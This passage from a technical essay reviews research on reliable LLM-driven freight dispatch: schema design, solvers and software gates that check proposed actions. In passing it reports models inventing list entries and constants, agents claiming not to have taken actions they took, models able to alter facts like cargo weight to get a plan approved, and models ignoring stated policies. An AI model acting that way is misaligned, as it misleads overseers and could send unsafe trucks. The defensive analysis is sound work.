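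Telling the models that fewer items were fine removed the effect on average, but it also made them miss more of the true items, 24.3% compared with 17.0% when the schema had no minimum. An operator therefore has to weigh the risk of invented stops against the risk of omitted ones.

Automatic retries made padding far worse. Many libraries check a model's output against the schema and, if it fails, send it back with the error message. When a list is short because the document is short, that message amounts to a second request for entries that don't exist. After one such retry, Qwen3.5-9B had put too many entries in 69.0% of these short lists, up from 10.0%, and Kimi K3 in 78.3%, up from 14.0%. A dispatch system should pass a failed record to a person, or at least tell the model on a retry that it may leave the list short, though Barali and Paudel did not test that kind of retry.

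Qwen3.5-9B padded more of its lists when it reasoned before answering, 81% to 83% compared with 43% to 47% without reasoning. In nearly nine out of ten of those padded outputs, the written reasoning included a statement that the document contained too few items.

The study did not test closed commercial models, which may pad lists less. GPT-5.5 invented complaints in only 3 of the 20 support tickets, although that schema also set a minimum. Published schemas rarely set minimums above 1, but 7.7% of a collection of 9,542 required at least one entry in some list. For dispatch, the simple solution is to set no minimum for any list whose length depends on the source.

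### Valid format, wrong value

Most fields in a dispatch record have an answer somewhere in the source, but a schema can't ensure that the model finds it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models by giving them a text, a question and a schema, and comparing every value in the output with a checked answer. On ordinary text, GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97% of cases, but only 82.5% of its values were right. The highest share of correct values from any model was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

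In one transcript, the target market for a product was "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35". The field is valid and the answer is plausible, so only a comparison with the transcript reveals the mistake. A model could make the same kind of error with a driver's phone call about delivery times.

The benchmark marks some answers wrong that a dispatcher would accept, such as "United States" when the expected answer is "USA", or a correct list in a different order. On the other hand, its transcripts were accurate, and live speech recognition on a call from a noisy cab would add errors.

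Singh and colleagues also enforced the schema for three models on the meeting transcripts, but this changed the share of correct values only slightly. The share rose from 23.7% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 19.0% to 21.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and fell from 18.0% to 17.3% for GPT-5.4.

Enforcing a schema can reduce the number of valid outputs when the schema is large. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on extracting data from 35 PDF documents, with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts produced valid output. With the providers' own enforcement modes, only 77 did. These modes are supposed to guarantee valid output, but each supports only part of the schema language. All the providers rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs from the prompt alone and so accounts for most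 of the net loss.

With enforcement, GPT-5.2's accuracy on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, but GPT-5's accuracy on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may compete with reading the document, but they did not test this. There were only ten agreements, and an invalid output scores zero on every field, so two failed documents would produce almost the same drop.

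Other studies found smaller effects. Zinnen, Mund and colleagues (2026), in *Lot Machine Multimodal Lot Extraction from Auction Catalogs*, scored models from 0 to 1 on old German auction catalogues. Enforcement raised two models' scores, from 0.72 to 0.75 and from 0.74 to 0.77, and lowered a third from 0.71 to 0.69. Without enforcement, however, the compressed models they ran on their own hardware produced no valid output. In tests of ordering agents, *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) found that enforcement changed the share of correct orders by between −1.7 and +4.3 percentage points.

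Small models have the most room to improve in following an output format. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that enforcing the format raised the share of valid output in five small models from between 79% and 93% to 100%, but did not fix errors of meaning, such as leaving out a call that the instruction required. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid schema can also take up capacity that a small model needs to work out the answer. A haulier that runs a small model on its own server will probably need to enforce the format, but can expect this to fix little besides formatting errors.

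### When models use a permitted "unknown"

The evidence on giving models a way out seems to conflict. Open-weight models almost never used "insufficient evidence" in the social-media test, yet a required status line before the answer nearly eliminated false answers after failed lookups. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| What was missing | Models | How the model could report it | Result |
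|---|---|---|---|
| An exact value, after a failed lookup | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Required status line before a free-text answer | Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87% |
| The text of replies to a post | Nine open-weight models | Permitted value inside each field | 60–100% invented content |
| The text of replies to a post | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Permitted value inside each field | 0% and 9% invented content |
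| Enough items to fill a list | Eight open-weight models | "N/A" as a list entry, with an enforced minimum | Padded lists fell from 90.1% to 51.0% |
| A suitable tool | Three small Qwen3 models | "None" as one of the enforced choices | 36–64% correctly chose "None" |

The last row comes from *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026). Each model had to choose one of ten tools or "None", and in half the cases none of the tools was suitable. The models did choose "None", but less often under the enforced format than when they could write freely. At worst, the share of correct refusals fell by 29.5 percentage points, from 65.0% to 35.5%, while the models became better at picking a tool when there was a suitable one, so enforcement had shifted them towards naming a tool. The prompts also contained two worked examples with the answer "None", so the rates would probably be lower without them.

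Open-weight models therefore seem to use a missing-value option some of the time. Even in the social-media test, Gemma 4 26B avoided inventing anything in 40% of trials when the schema permitted "insufficient evidence". In the list experiment, the "N/A" option reduced the rate of false entries for empty documents from 82.4% to 30.0%.

The choice of model explains part of the difference. Two small models, Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, were tested on both the social-media and list tasks and hardly used the option in either. GPT-5.5 and Opus used it nearly every time. Size doesn't fully explain this, because Sonnet used the option less often than the smaller Haiku. No study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with a permitted value inside a field, or the open-weight models with a status line.

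The results also depend on the task. Sonnet described the mood of unseen replies in 90% of trials but never invented the words of an untranscribed customer. A model can infer a mood from a count of likes, but it has much less basis for inferring a redacted account balance. Baseline honesty also varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already honest about most failed lookups before Sethi and colleagues added the status line, while most of the open-weight models invented reactions even in free text. A status line may work by strengthening a habit that a model already has, but none of these experiments tests that hypothesis.

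Position is the most appealing explanation for the advantage of an early status line, but that advantage is also a hypothesis. A status line comes before the answer, and each token a model writes influences the ones after it, so a model that has written FAILED is less likely to continue with a number. A permitted value inside a field competes directly with all the concrete answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shows that position can matter. When "unknown" was the first option in a multiple-choice list, the model abstained 92.6% of the time, compared with about 95% when it came later, and 7.8% of the items changed between an answer and an abstention depending on position alone. However, that study moved an option within a list and did not compare a status before the answer with one inside it.

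The list of failures in the status-line prompt may also have helped. An operator can test these explanations separately by running one model on the same records with the status before the value, after it, and inside the field, each with and without that list.

### A schema with a known branch and a missing branch

In one of the support-ticket trials, Opus neither filled in the required fields nor replied in prose. It returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A dispatch schema can ask for this from the start. Each field is then either known, with a value and a source, or missing, with a reason:

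```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "remaining_hours": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status": {"const": "known"},
            "source_id": {"type": "string"},
            "quote": {"type": "string"},
            "value": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 24}
          },
          "required": ["status", "source_id", "quote", "value"],
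          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status": {"const": "missing"},
            "reason": {"enum": ["not_stated", "unreadable",
                                "contradictory", "expired",
                                "lookup_failed", "other"]}
          },
          "required": ["status", "reason"],
          "additionalProperties": false
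        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["remaining_hours"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

For the driver with no recorded hours, the correct output is the status "missing" and the reason "not_stated". The missing branch has no value field, so a model that chooses it can't add a guess. In the known branch, the model has to name a source and quote it before writing the number, so software can run the quotation check. Facts already in a database don't belong in this schema. A field that may not apply, such as the trailer weight of a truck without a trailer, needs a third branch.

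The status comes first because this order may help and does no harm if it doesn't. JSON does not fix the order of fields, so the developer has to check that the decoder follows the schema's order.

With both branches open, the model can report a missing value, and the software leaves the probabilities of the two branches unchanged. Suppose the model gives "missing" a probability of 0.70 and "known" 0.30. Software that always takes the most likely token will write "missing", while software that draws at random according to the probabilities will write "known" in about three runs out of ten. Once the model has written "known", the grammar requires a source, a quotation and a number, whether or not they exist. The schema can therefore still force the model to invent an answer, but a check can catch it because an invented quotation won't match any source.

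A matching quotation can still come from the wrong message, or the model can misread it, for example by taking "good until 6" to mean six hours when the driver meant six o'clock. A model may also mark a value as missing when an email states it, and the list experiment suggests that permission to leave things out makes this more common. An operator should therefore also test the schema on records that contain the value.

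The two branches also make the schema several times longer, and providers may reject large schemas. Asking for a few fields at a time reduces that risk. If a provider rejects the schema or an output fails a check, the software should record the field as missing and give the technical reason, rather than fall back on a simpler schema with a plain number field.

A record can pass every check and still misreport what its source contains. *When JSON Is Not Enough* recommends never letting schema-valid output carry out a transaction directly. In its ordering tests, 8.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs were still unsafe with the schema enforced, down from 13.3% without it.

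## Passing the decision to a solver

Once the record is complete and valid, the system must still choose the truck's route. A language model can translate the request into a formal problem and let a solver find the plan. If the model chose the route itself, nobody could tell whether it had applied every limit. A formal problem consists of variables (the choices still open), constraints (the conditions every acceptable plan must meet) and an objective (the quantity to make as small or as large as possible).

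### The truck as a formal problem

Suppose a phone call to the driver has confirmed that the truck has not reached the junction and that the driver has enough hours for either route. The short route takes 3 hours, the long route takes 5, and the hospital needs its medicines within 6. Only the cargo weight, w, is still unknown.

The variables `short` and `long` are each 1 if the truck takes that route and 0 if it doesn't:

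```
minimise     3·short + 5·long
subject to   short + long = 1
             (14 + w)·short ≤ 40
             (14 + w)·long  ≤ 44
             3·short + 5·long ≤ 6
```

The first constraint makes the truck take exactly one route. The next two are the bridge limits. Each applies only if the truck takes that bridge's route, because otherwise the truck's weight is multiplied by 0. The last constraint is the deadline.

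If the language model fills in 22 t for w, the gross weight is 36 t and both routes are allowed. The solver picks the short one and reports it as optimal, which is correct for a cargo of 22 t. If the cargo really weighs 27 t, the truck will weigh 41 t when it reaches the bridge, which has a 40 t limit.

The safe version requires the constraints to hold for every weight from 0 to 28 t, which is the earlier test of whether a gap matters, written for a solver. Software therefore sets w to the maximum, 28 t. The short route would then require 42 ≤ 40, which is false, so the solver returns the long route. With a deadline of 4 hours, it returns no plan.

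| How the weight enters the problem | 6-hour deadline | 4-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Invented constant of 22 t | Short route | Short route |
| Every weight from 0 to 28 t must be safe | Long route | No plan |
| The solver may choose a weight from 0 to 28 t | Short route | Short route |

The last row shows an easy mistake to make. If a programmer, or a model writing code, declares w as another variable between 0 and 28, the solver can set it to 0 t and return the short route, because the route now has to be legal for only some weight in that range, not for every weight. Both versions contain the same two bounds, so someone skimming the code may miss the difference, but a test case like this one reveals it.

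"No plan" means that neither route is both fast enough and safe for every possible weight. The truck isn't necessarily overweight, and if the shipper then confirms 22 t, the short route becomes available.

### OptiGuide and its successors

Microsoft researchers presented an early system of this kind, OptiGuide, in 2023. According to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), it translated planners' questions into optimisation code, ran a solver, and explained the result in plain language. In Microsoft's cloud supply chain, it was over 90% accurate on questions about where to place servers.

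*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) continues this work with what-if questions, such as whether a company could still meet all demand if it closed one factory. The planning tool already contains a formal problem that includes the business requirements, so the language model only has to express the change. This is a much smaller task than writing the whole problem, and the model has fewer chances to omit a constraint.

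Ishai Menache and Konstantina Mellou, who worked on OptiGuide, have since co-written two more ambitious papers. *OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to write entire formal problems from text. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model and a solver together to repair problems that lack a rule or a variable.

### How the airlift system checks its interpretation

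Yang and colleagues try to catch misread requests before the solver starts. In their airlift system, a language model sorts requests into lookups, changes and plans, and writes the goal in a planning language that an existing solver accepts.

A separate model then converts the request and its label into a point on a kind of map with many dimensions. The researchers trained this model on 400 labelled requests so that requests of the same type would lie close together. They used another 200 to measure how often a point at a given distance from the centre of a cluster belongs to a different type. In simplified form, the system's confidence for a request at distance d is

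1 − (examples of other types within d) / (all examples within d)

Suppose 80 of the 200 examples lie within some distance of the "plan" centre and 6 of those 80 are not plans. A request at that distance gets a confidence of 1 − 6/80, or 0.925. At a larger distance that takes in 100 examples, 24 of them not plans, the confidence falls to 0.76. When the confidence is below a set threshold, the system asks the user a question, such as whether to minimise cost or time. A higher threshold catches more misreadings but interrupts the user more often.

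Yang and colleagues call this figure a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of a correct reading, but the formula averages over all the cases closer to the centre. In the invented example, 20 cases lie between the two distances, and 18 of them are not plans. A request at the outer edge would get a confidence of 0.76 even though only about one in ten of its nearest neighbours is a plan. An operator should therefore measure the error rate separately for requests near the threshold.

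The researchers also used this confidence figure to rank alternative readings of each request, then trained GPT-4o-mini on 100 samples to prefer the higher-ranked ones. This training raised accuracy from 73% to 96%, as reported earlier, and the tuned model beat several larger ones, including GPT-5. The larger models had only a short instruction and no training on the three categories, so the comparison mainly shows that a small model can learn a narrow task from few examples.

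Fine-tuning reached only 75% without the map, but 92% with the map and a simpler confidence score. The gap between 92% and 96% is at most eight of the 200 test requests, so the map seems to matter much more than the formula.

The paper's introduction describes a system that also measures its uncertainty about individual fields, such as the destination or the deadline, but the experiments test only the choice among three request types. A request can be correctly labelled as a plan and still reach the solver with an invented cargo weight.

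### SafeRun's fixed rules

*SafeRun* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of work to training plans for runners. The language model can call only a few predefined functions, which set the weekly distance, the number of runs, and the type or distance of a session on a given day. A solver then builds the plan under safety rules that the model can't change. For example, hard sessions may not fall on consecutive days or exceed 10% of the week's distance, and no run may exceed 50%.

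The researchers paired 100 requests with four runner profiles each and tested five models in three ways:

| Method | Safe plans, average | Safe plans, GPT-5 | Safe plans, GPT-4.1-mini | Instruction score, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the plan, with the rules in its prompt | 79.1% | 99.8% | 67.8% | 69.2 |
| Model writes and runs its own code | 97.6% | 100% | 96.2% | 80.3 |
| Model calls the fixed solver (SafeRun) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.5 |

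SafeRun's perfect safety score is nearly automatic because the solver enforces the kind of rules the test checks. The other two rows are more informative. With only a prompt, GPT-5 broke a rule in about one plan out of 400, while GPT-4.1-mini broke one in nearly a third. The gap is smaller with stronger models, but only the fixed solver gives the same result with every model. A plan can satisfy every safety rule and still not be what the runner asked for. The instruction score, which another language model assigned on a scale of 0 to 100, hardly differs between the last two methods.

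In SafeRun, the solver sets how far the athlete runs each day, so it controls most of the numbers in its own safety rules. Its rule about consecutive hard sessions therefore holds even if the language model misinterprets the request. A dispatch solver can't set a cargo's weight, so a rule about bridge limits can't be relied on if the weight it is given is wrong.

The nearest equivalent to a cargo weight is the weekly distance, which the model enters in a function call. The tool description caps this distance at 100 km, with no lower cap for beginners. If a beginner asks for 30 km and the model enters 80, most of the other limits rise in proportion, and the solver can still return a plan that counts as safe.

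The written rules and the software can also differ. The paper allows two hard sessions a week, but the tool description allows only one. The stricter limit doesn't harm a runner, but a dispatch office has a serious problem if its manual gives a bridge limit of 40 t and its software uses 44 t.

The benchmark contains only requests for which a safe plan exists, so it does not test refusal. When SafeRun's solver finds no plan, it sends feedback to the model, which can try again within a limit of five rounds. The model can adjust the runner's request but not the safety rules. A dispatch system that lets the model enter the cargo weight would be much less safe, because the model could get a plan approved by changing 28 t to 22 t. The model should therefore not be able to change facts or safety limits when it retries.

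### A correct answer to the wrong problem

A solver's guarantee covers only the formal problem it receives. *SemOPT* (2026) calls it a semantic error when that problem doesn't match the request, and a syntactic error when the code fails or the solver finds no feasible plan. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, cites an extreme case from tests of a checking method called ReLoop, in which DeepSeek-V3.2's code gave the solver a feasible problem 91.1% of the time but a correct one only 0.5% of the time.

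**Omitted constraints** are hard to find because they often leave the answer unchanged. In an example from *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025), a model left out the capacity constraints and the solution still matched the correct one. With a 20 t load, the truck problem likewise gives the short route with or without the bridge limits. A test on ordinary loads would miss the omission, which would matter only when a load is heavy. In *OptArgus* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues had experts label 6,292 problems written by language models. For some models, up to 31.1% of the problems that gave the right optimal value still contained an error.

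ReLoop looks for missing constraints by changing a limit and checking whether the result changes. For a truck with a gross weight of 36 t, lowering the short route's limit from 40 t to 30 t should rule that route out. If the solver still chooses it, the constraint is missing. The change must be large enough to affect the result, since lowering the limit to 38 t would change nothing even in a correct problem. In *ORSMT* (2026), ReLoop also wrongly passed 1,090 of 1,109 programs that allowed decisions they should have ruled out.

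Sometimes the request leaves out the rule. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, took 100 planning problems, removed rules and objectives such as whether a courier has to return to the starting point, and let models question a simulated user. The best of four models, Claude Opus 4.8, asked about all the important missing items in 58.3% of runs. A method that keeps a list of open gaps raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 50.6% to 67.5% with multiple-choice questions, but the model then asked roughly ten questions per problem instead of two or three. A dispatcher with 15 minutes before a junction can't answer that many for every truck.

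TACIT looks for unstated rules in experts' past decisions, and it repaired 78.9% of 38 faulty problems. If dispatchers never send full trailers over a certain bridge, such a system could propose a weight limit. The proposed number would be an estimate, so an engineer should look up the bridge's real limit before adding the rule.

**Invented constants** appear when a model needs a number to finish the code. Zhang and colleagues found that 29% of the problems in one test set lacked data, and that OpenAI's o-series models made up reasonable values for them. One problem was to assign six types of aircraft to seven routes. It gave three of the 42 costs, followed by "and so on". The completed version has all 42, many in patterns such as 3,555, 3,666, 3,777 and 3,888. The researchers wanted these values because they were repairing fictional exercises, and they checked the repairs by hand. An airline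 that ran the same code would get the optimal assignment for a set of costs that were almost all invented.

Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, measured the effect of such guesses by removing numbers from 1,723 complete problems. When the system kept the model's guesses, the optimal value was correct in 5.6% to 34.2% of cases, depending on the problem set. When it asked about the guessed numbers, the optimal value was correct in 27.0% to 87.6% of cases, usually after one or two questions. The simulated user always knew the exact answer, but a shipper may not. Questions also can't fix a badly formulated problem, and on the hardest set only 46.0% of optimal values were correct even with every number supplied.

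SAILOR counts a number as known if it appears in the user's text. This is a useful first filter, but an invented weight of 22 tonnes could pass it if the email mentions 22 pallets.

*NLData2Opt* (2026) tests whether language models can forecast missing parameters before optimising. Forecasting makes sense for next month's demand, which nobody can look up, but not for details of cargo already on a truck.

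**Wrong units** can make a loaded truck look almost empty. If the fleet database stores the unladen weight as 14,000 kg and the model enters the cargo as 22, meaning tonnes, the solver calculates a gross weight of 14,022 kg. The truck then passes both bridge limits. A rule that cargo must be between 0 and 28,000 kg doesn't catch the error, since 22 is in that range. Software should store the unit with every number, convert units itself, and reject any number without a unit.

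### Templates, database values and reading back

A dispatch office can avoid most omissions by having engineers write the formal problem once, as a fixed template. The model then only chooses a template and identifies the truck, the order and the request:

```json
{
  "template": "choose_route",
  "truck_id": "T-17",
  "order_id": "4471",
  "deadline": {"source_id": "msg-208", "quote": "needed by 16:00"}
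}
```

The template gives the model no field for entering a weight or a bridge limit, and the model can't drop a constraint. If the engineers forget a constraint, every plan lacks it, but they can review and test one template far more thoroughly than thousands of freshly written problems. Templates are less flexible, though, and a request that fits none of them has to go to a person.

*MAFIG* (Zhao, Si and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach for ports, warehouses and aircraft decks. When an emergency disrupts the schedule, its models rewrite the affected functions of the scheduling software. The reported success rates in simulations are 95% to 98%. This approach can handle emergencies that nobody foresaw, but a model that can rewrite a function can also remove a safety limit from it. For a bridge, the limits should stay in code that the model has no permission to edit.

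Templates don't prevent invented constants unless software also supplies the numbers. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes a useful interface in which one step produces a table of values and the next builds the problem using only references to that table. Before the solver runs, software rejects any reference to a value that isn't in the table. In the paper, a language model fills the table from a text, so a wrong value can still enter there. A dispatch office should fill it from its databases instead. If the weight of order 4471 is missing, the software inserts the range from 0 t to the trailer's rating, or stops if no reliable range exists.

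These defences can't tell whether the model picked the right order or understood what the dispatcher wanted. For that, the system can read the formal problem back before it solves it:

> Truck T-17 must deliver order 4471 by 16:00. Its cargo weight is unknown, so the plan must be safe for any weight from 0 to 28 t. Bridge limits of 40 t and 44 t were applied, but no height limits were applied.

Ordinary software should write the dispatcher's summary from the values and constraints that the solver will receive, because a language model might describe the intended problem even when the solver's input differs from it. A dispatcher can't easily notice that a constraint, such as a height limit, is missing from the summary. The summary should therefore include a fixed list of constraint types, each marked as applied or not.

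*Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* also calls for intermediate forms that people can check, because the cost of a finished route cannot show whether a model understood the constraints. But none of these studies measures how often working dispatchers catch an error in a summary, and someone who approves fifty a day may stop reading them. An operator can measure the catch rate by occasionally inserting a wrong order number in a training exercise. A correct plan can still become unsafe if a bridge closes after the solver finishes, so the limits need another check just before the truck leaves.

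## Checking every action before it is carried out

The solver's plan is still a proposal, and a truck moves only when a program sends the driver an instruction. A gate is ordinary software that checks each proposed action against rules and current data, and only the gate can carry the action out. The language model can propose "release truck T-17 on the short route", but it cannot send that instruction to the driver.

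The gate works only if the model can't bypass it, for example with a password for the drivers' messaging system. *How Would You Architect an AI-Native TMS* therefore limits the model to narrow operations, such as drafting a load or recommending carriers, and gives it no write access to live tables. A broad command such as "update shipment" would be hard to check because it could change anything from a phone number to a delivery address. The gate should also keep its own log of what happened, since some agents take an action and then report that they didn't.

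### Five checks

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, built a gate for teams of robots that a language model directs. Adapted to dispatch, its checks are:

1. The action exists.
2. Every value in it comes from a permitted source.
3. It matches what the dispatcher requested.
4. Its preconditions hold now.
5. It is the next step in the agreed order.

In simplified Python, the gate looks like this:

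```python
def gate(step, job, records):
    if step.action not in ALLOWED_ACTIONS:
        return refuse("no such action")

    for name, arg in step.args.items():
        if arg.source not in PERMITTED_SOURCES[name]:
            return refuse(name + ": source not permitted")
        if records.read(arg.source, arg.record_id, name) != arg.value:
            return refuse(name + ": value not in that record")

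    for name, wanted in job.request.items():
        if step.args[name].value != wanted:
            return refuse(name + ": differs from the request")

    for rule in PRECONDITIONS[step.action]:
        if rule(step, records) is not True:
            return refuse(rule.name)

    if step.action != job.next_action:
        return refuse("out of order")

    return carry_out(step)
```

`job` holds the truck, order and destination that the dispatcher confirmed. The `is not True` test serves the same purpose as IS TRUE in the database check, so the gate also blocks the action when a missing value leaves a rule neither true nor false.

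If a proposal leaves out the destination, this code crashes at the third check. The program that calls the gate has to treat a crash as a refusal. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) takes the opposite approach in a simulated airline booking system, letting a booking change go ahead when a gate's own code fails so that programming errors don't block legitimate customers. That may be acceptable for seat reservations, but not when the gate is checking a bridge limit.

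### The truck at the gate

As in the solver example, only the cargo weight is still missing. The model guesses 22 t, adds it to the recorded 14 t, and proposes the short route with a gross weight of 36 t.

The gate has to check where a weight came from as well as its size, because a guess can't be identified from the number alone. If the gate only compared numbers, it would release the truck because 36 is less than 40, even though the 36 is a guess. In this example, the permitted sources for a weight are the weighbridge and the delivery note.

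| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, 36 t, source "model estimate" | Refuse | The model is not a permitted source for weights |
| Short route, 36 t, source "weighbridge ticket 88" | Refuse | No such ticket exists |
| Short route, no weight given | Refuse | The truck could weigh 42 t |
| Long route, no weight given | Carry out | Even 42 t is within the 44 t limit |
| Long route, to a different hospital | Refuse | The dispatcher named another destination |

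The third and fourth decisions depend on a bridge rule that uses the trailer's rated maximum whenever the records contain no accepted weight.

Only 14 t of the 36 t comes from the fleet records, and the rest is a guess. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a gate that tags every value with its sources and combines the tags conservatively when it combines values. By that rule, the whole 36 t counts as a guess.

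The model must not be able to write those tags itself. The gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) takes facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. Users can also be wrong or dishonest. In one airline task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. The agent handled all 16 runs correctly with a gate that read the booking record, and at most 1 in 16 without such a gate. Likewise, an email claiming that a bridge's limit "is now 44 t" should have no effect on a gate that reads the limit from the road authority's register.

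Checking where each number came from stops a model from inventing numbers, but it doesn't ensure that the model completes the task. In *PEN-STACK* (2026), a system for designing changes to genomes, an audit compared every number in a model's plan with the tool results. Neither a very small model nor one about 80 times larger invented any numbers, but the small one didn't address most of the required fields.

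### Better information compared with enforcement

A developer who sees a model propose impossible actions may first try to inform it better, by listing the available trucks, routes and limits in the prompt. Liu and colleagues measured how far that goes, separately from the effect of a gate. In their simulation, a drone searches for an injured person and a wheeled rover drives to the position the drone reports. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, planned 20 missions under each of four conditions:

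- **No list:** the model gets the request but no list of what the robots can do.
- **Skill list:** the prompt lists the robots' skills and the area they may enter.
- **List and rules:** the prompt also contains the rules on the order of steps, but no software enforces them.
- **Gate:** the prompt is the same as under "list and rules", and a gate checks each step before a robot receives it. The model may replan once.

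The researchers repeated the comparison for a task in which a humanoid robot loads objects onto a four-legged one, with software standing in for the robots.

| Measure | No list | Skill list | List and rules | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and rover: steps that matched real skills | 51% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Drone and rover: invalid steps sent | 53% | 23% | 23% | 0% |
| Humanoid crew: steps that matched real skills | 9% | 91% | 97% | 97% |
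| Humanoid crew: invalid steps sent | 94% | 29% | 26% | 0% |

The skill list removed most of the invented actions, but more than a fifth of the steps that reached the robots were still invalid. Adding the rules to the prompt changed little.

One reason is that some facts do not exist yet when the model writes its plan. The rover's destination is unknown until the drone finds the victim, so the prompt cannot include it. The plan therefore refers to "the victim's position", and the gate looks up the coordinates when the rover is about to leave. A dispatch plan can likewise refer to "the weight on the weighbridge ticket" before the truck has been weighed.

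The researchers injected a fault into eight of the 20 missions in each test. In the drone simulation, a robot was unavailable in four of them, the destination was outside the permitted area in two, and the search failed in two, once with a corrupted position and once because the drone missed the person. When the rules were only in the prompt, the system sent all eight faulty steps, and six made a robot move. One rover kept driving towards a forbidden destination until the mission's 300-second limit. In the other two missions, no robot moved, but only because the navigation software rejected the malformed positions. The gate stopped all eight faulty steps and refused no valid ones.

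The gate condition also allowed a second plan, which might have explained part of the improvement. To rule this out, the researchers had the model write one plan for each mission of the humanoid crew and ran the identical plans with and without the gate. Nine of the 35 steps were invalid and went out when there was no gate, but the gate stopped all of them.

Like SafeRun's perfect safety score, the 0% follows largely from the design, so the figures for the informed models without a gate are more useful. The samples are also small. The 95% confidence intervals for the two 0% results reach 8% and 10%, and only two trials used physical robots, both with the request "bring me the red cube". People wrote the skill lists and rules by hand, with just four workflows per crew, and Liu and colleagues leave open how far the approach scales.

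A newer and larger model also breaks some of the rules in its prompt. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on episodes meant to provoke violations. The model made forbidden calls in over 98% of episodes without the policy in its prompt, and in 13% to 15% with it.

### A valid destination that nobody requested

Giving the model more information also changed the kind of mistake it made. One user asked the robots to carry a red cube to "the rooftop helipad", which was not on their list of locations. With no skill list, the model invented a skill. With the list, it chose a real skill but kept the unknown destination, which any check of place names would catch. With the list and the rules, it replaced the helipad with "dropoff", a real location that nobody had mentioned.

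If a hospital is missing from a haulier's site list, a well-informed model may choose another hospital in the same town. The truck would then pass the bridge checks and deliver the medicines to the wrong building. This error is harder to detect than an invented place because every name in the plan is valid. Liu and colleagues call it retrieval-induced substitution. They give examples but don't report how often it occurs, and they say it is unknown how the error varies between models.

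The gate's third check prevents this by comparing the plan with the request. Under this rule, which Liu and colleagues call request containment, the plan may not replace anything the user specified with a different registered value just to become executable. The comparison works only if the request on file is independent of the model. If the model misread the email and also filled in the job record, the plan and the record will show the same wrong hospital, so a dispatcher has to confirm the destination first.

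As with the solver, a model that can enter a new weight after a plan is refused can retry with a substitute weight and get the plan approved. From a refusal such as "gross weight may be 42 t, limit 40 t", the model can also learn what weight would pass.

A retry may therefore change choices, such as the route, the departure time or the vehicle, but not the facts, the request or the limits. Software can enforce this by filling in the weight, the destination and the bridge limits from the records on every attempt and ignoring whatever the model writes for them. The gate can then explain its refusals in full, which helps the model correct its mistakes. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) recommends reporting where the failure occurred, what the check found and what it expected.

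Even with an explanation, many retries fail. In the pilot study *VReAct* (2026), fixed checks rejected 24 answers, and the model replaced 8 of them with answers that passed. An agent in the airline study kept triggering the same gate and failed the task in all five attempts. Liu and colleagues allow one new plan before rejecting the mission. This second attempt rescued none of the eight faulty missions in the simulation, because the researchers had made those faults impossible to repair, so rejection was the right outcome.

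*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested a gate that blocks a forbidden call with a warning but lets the identical call through if the model repeats it. Five of seven models followed the procedures better with this gate, and they rarely repeated a blocked call. But when the gate enforces a bridge limit, a single repeated call is enough to cause an accident.

### When the rules are wrong

Researchers have tested gates on booking systems more extensively than gates on robots, but the results are less clear-cut. Reddy and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks five times each with GPT-4o mini, an older small model. In 78% of the failed runs, the final booking was wrong even though no tool had reported an error. Four hand-written gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%.

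Almost all of the gain came from a gate on cancellations, whose 161 refusals were all correct. A gate on baggage changes was correct in only 2 of its 42 refusals. A dispatch gate with the baggage gate's record would hold up 40 legitimate trucks for every two it rightly stopped, and dispatchers would soon look for a way to switch it off.

Gates that checked each action before it was carried out gave no added benefit in a simulated shop whose tools already rejected forbidden changes. An operator can therefore start by finding out which actions its existing software accepts without checking them.

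Writing rules by hand is slow, so Yu and colleagues had a language model translate written policies into rules and used ordinary software to repair or discard the faulty ones. One clause required the user to be authenticated before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookups that perform the authentication. A haulier's rule of "no action without a confirmed weight" could fail in the same way by blocking the request to the weighbridge for that weight.

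After these repairs, the gate reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the agent's changes to airline bookings, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop. Yu and colleagues counted violations against a separate reference version of the policy. The remaining violations probably include breaches of clauses that the translated rules covered badly or missed, so these figures are a better guide to what to expect in practice than the robots' 0%.

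### Filters that search the text

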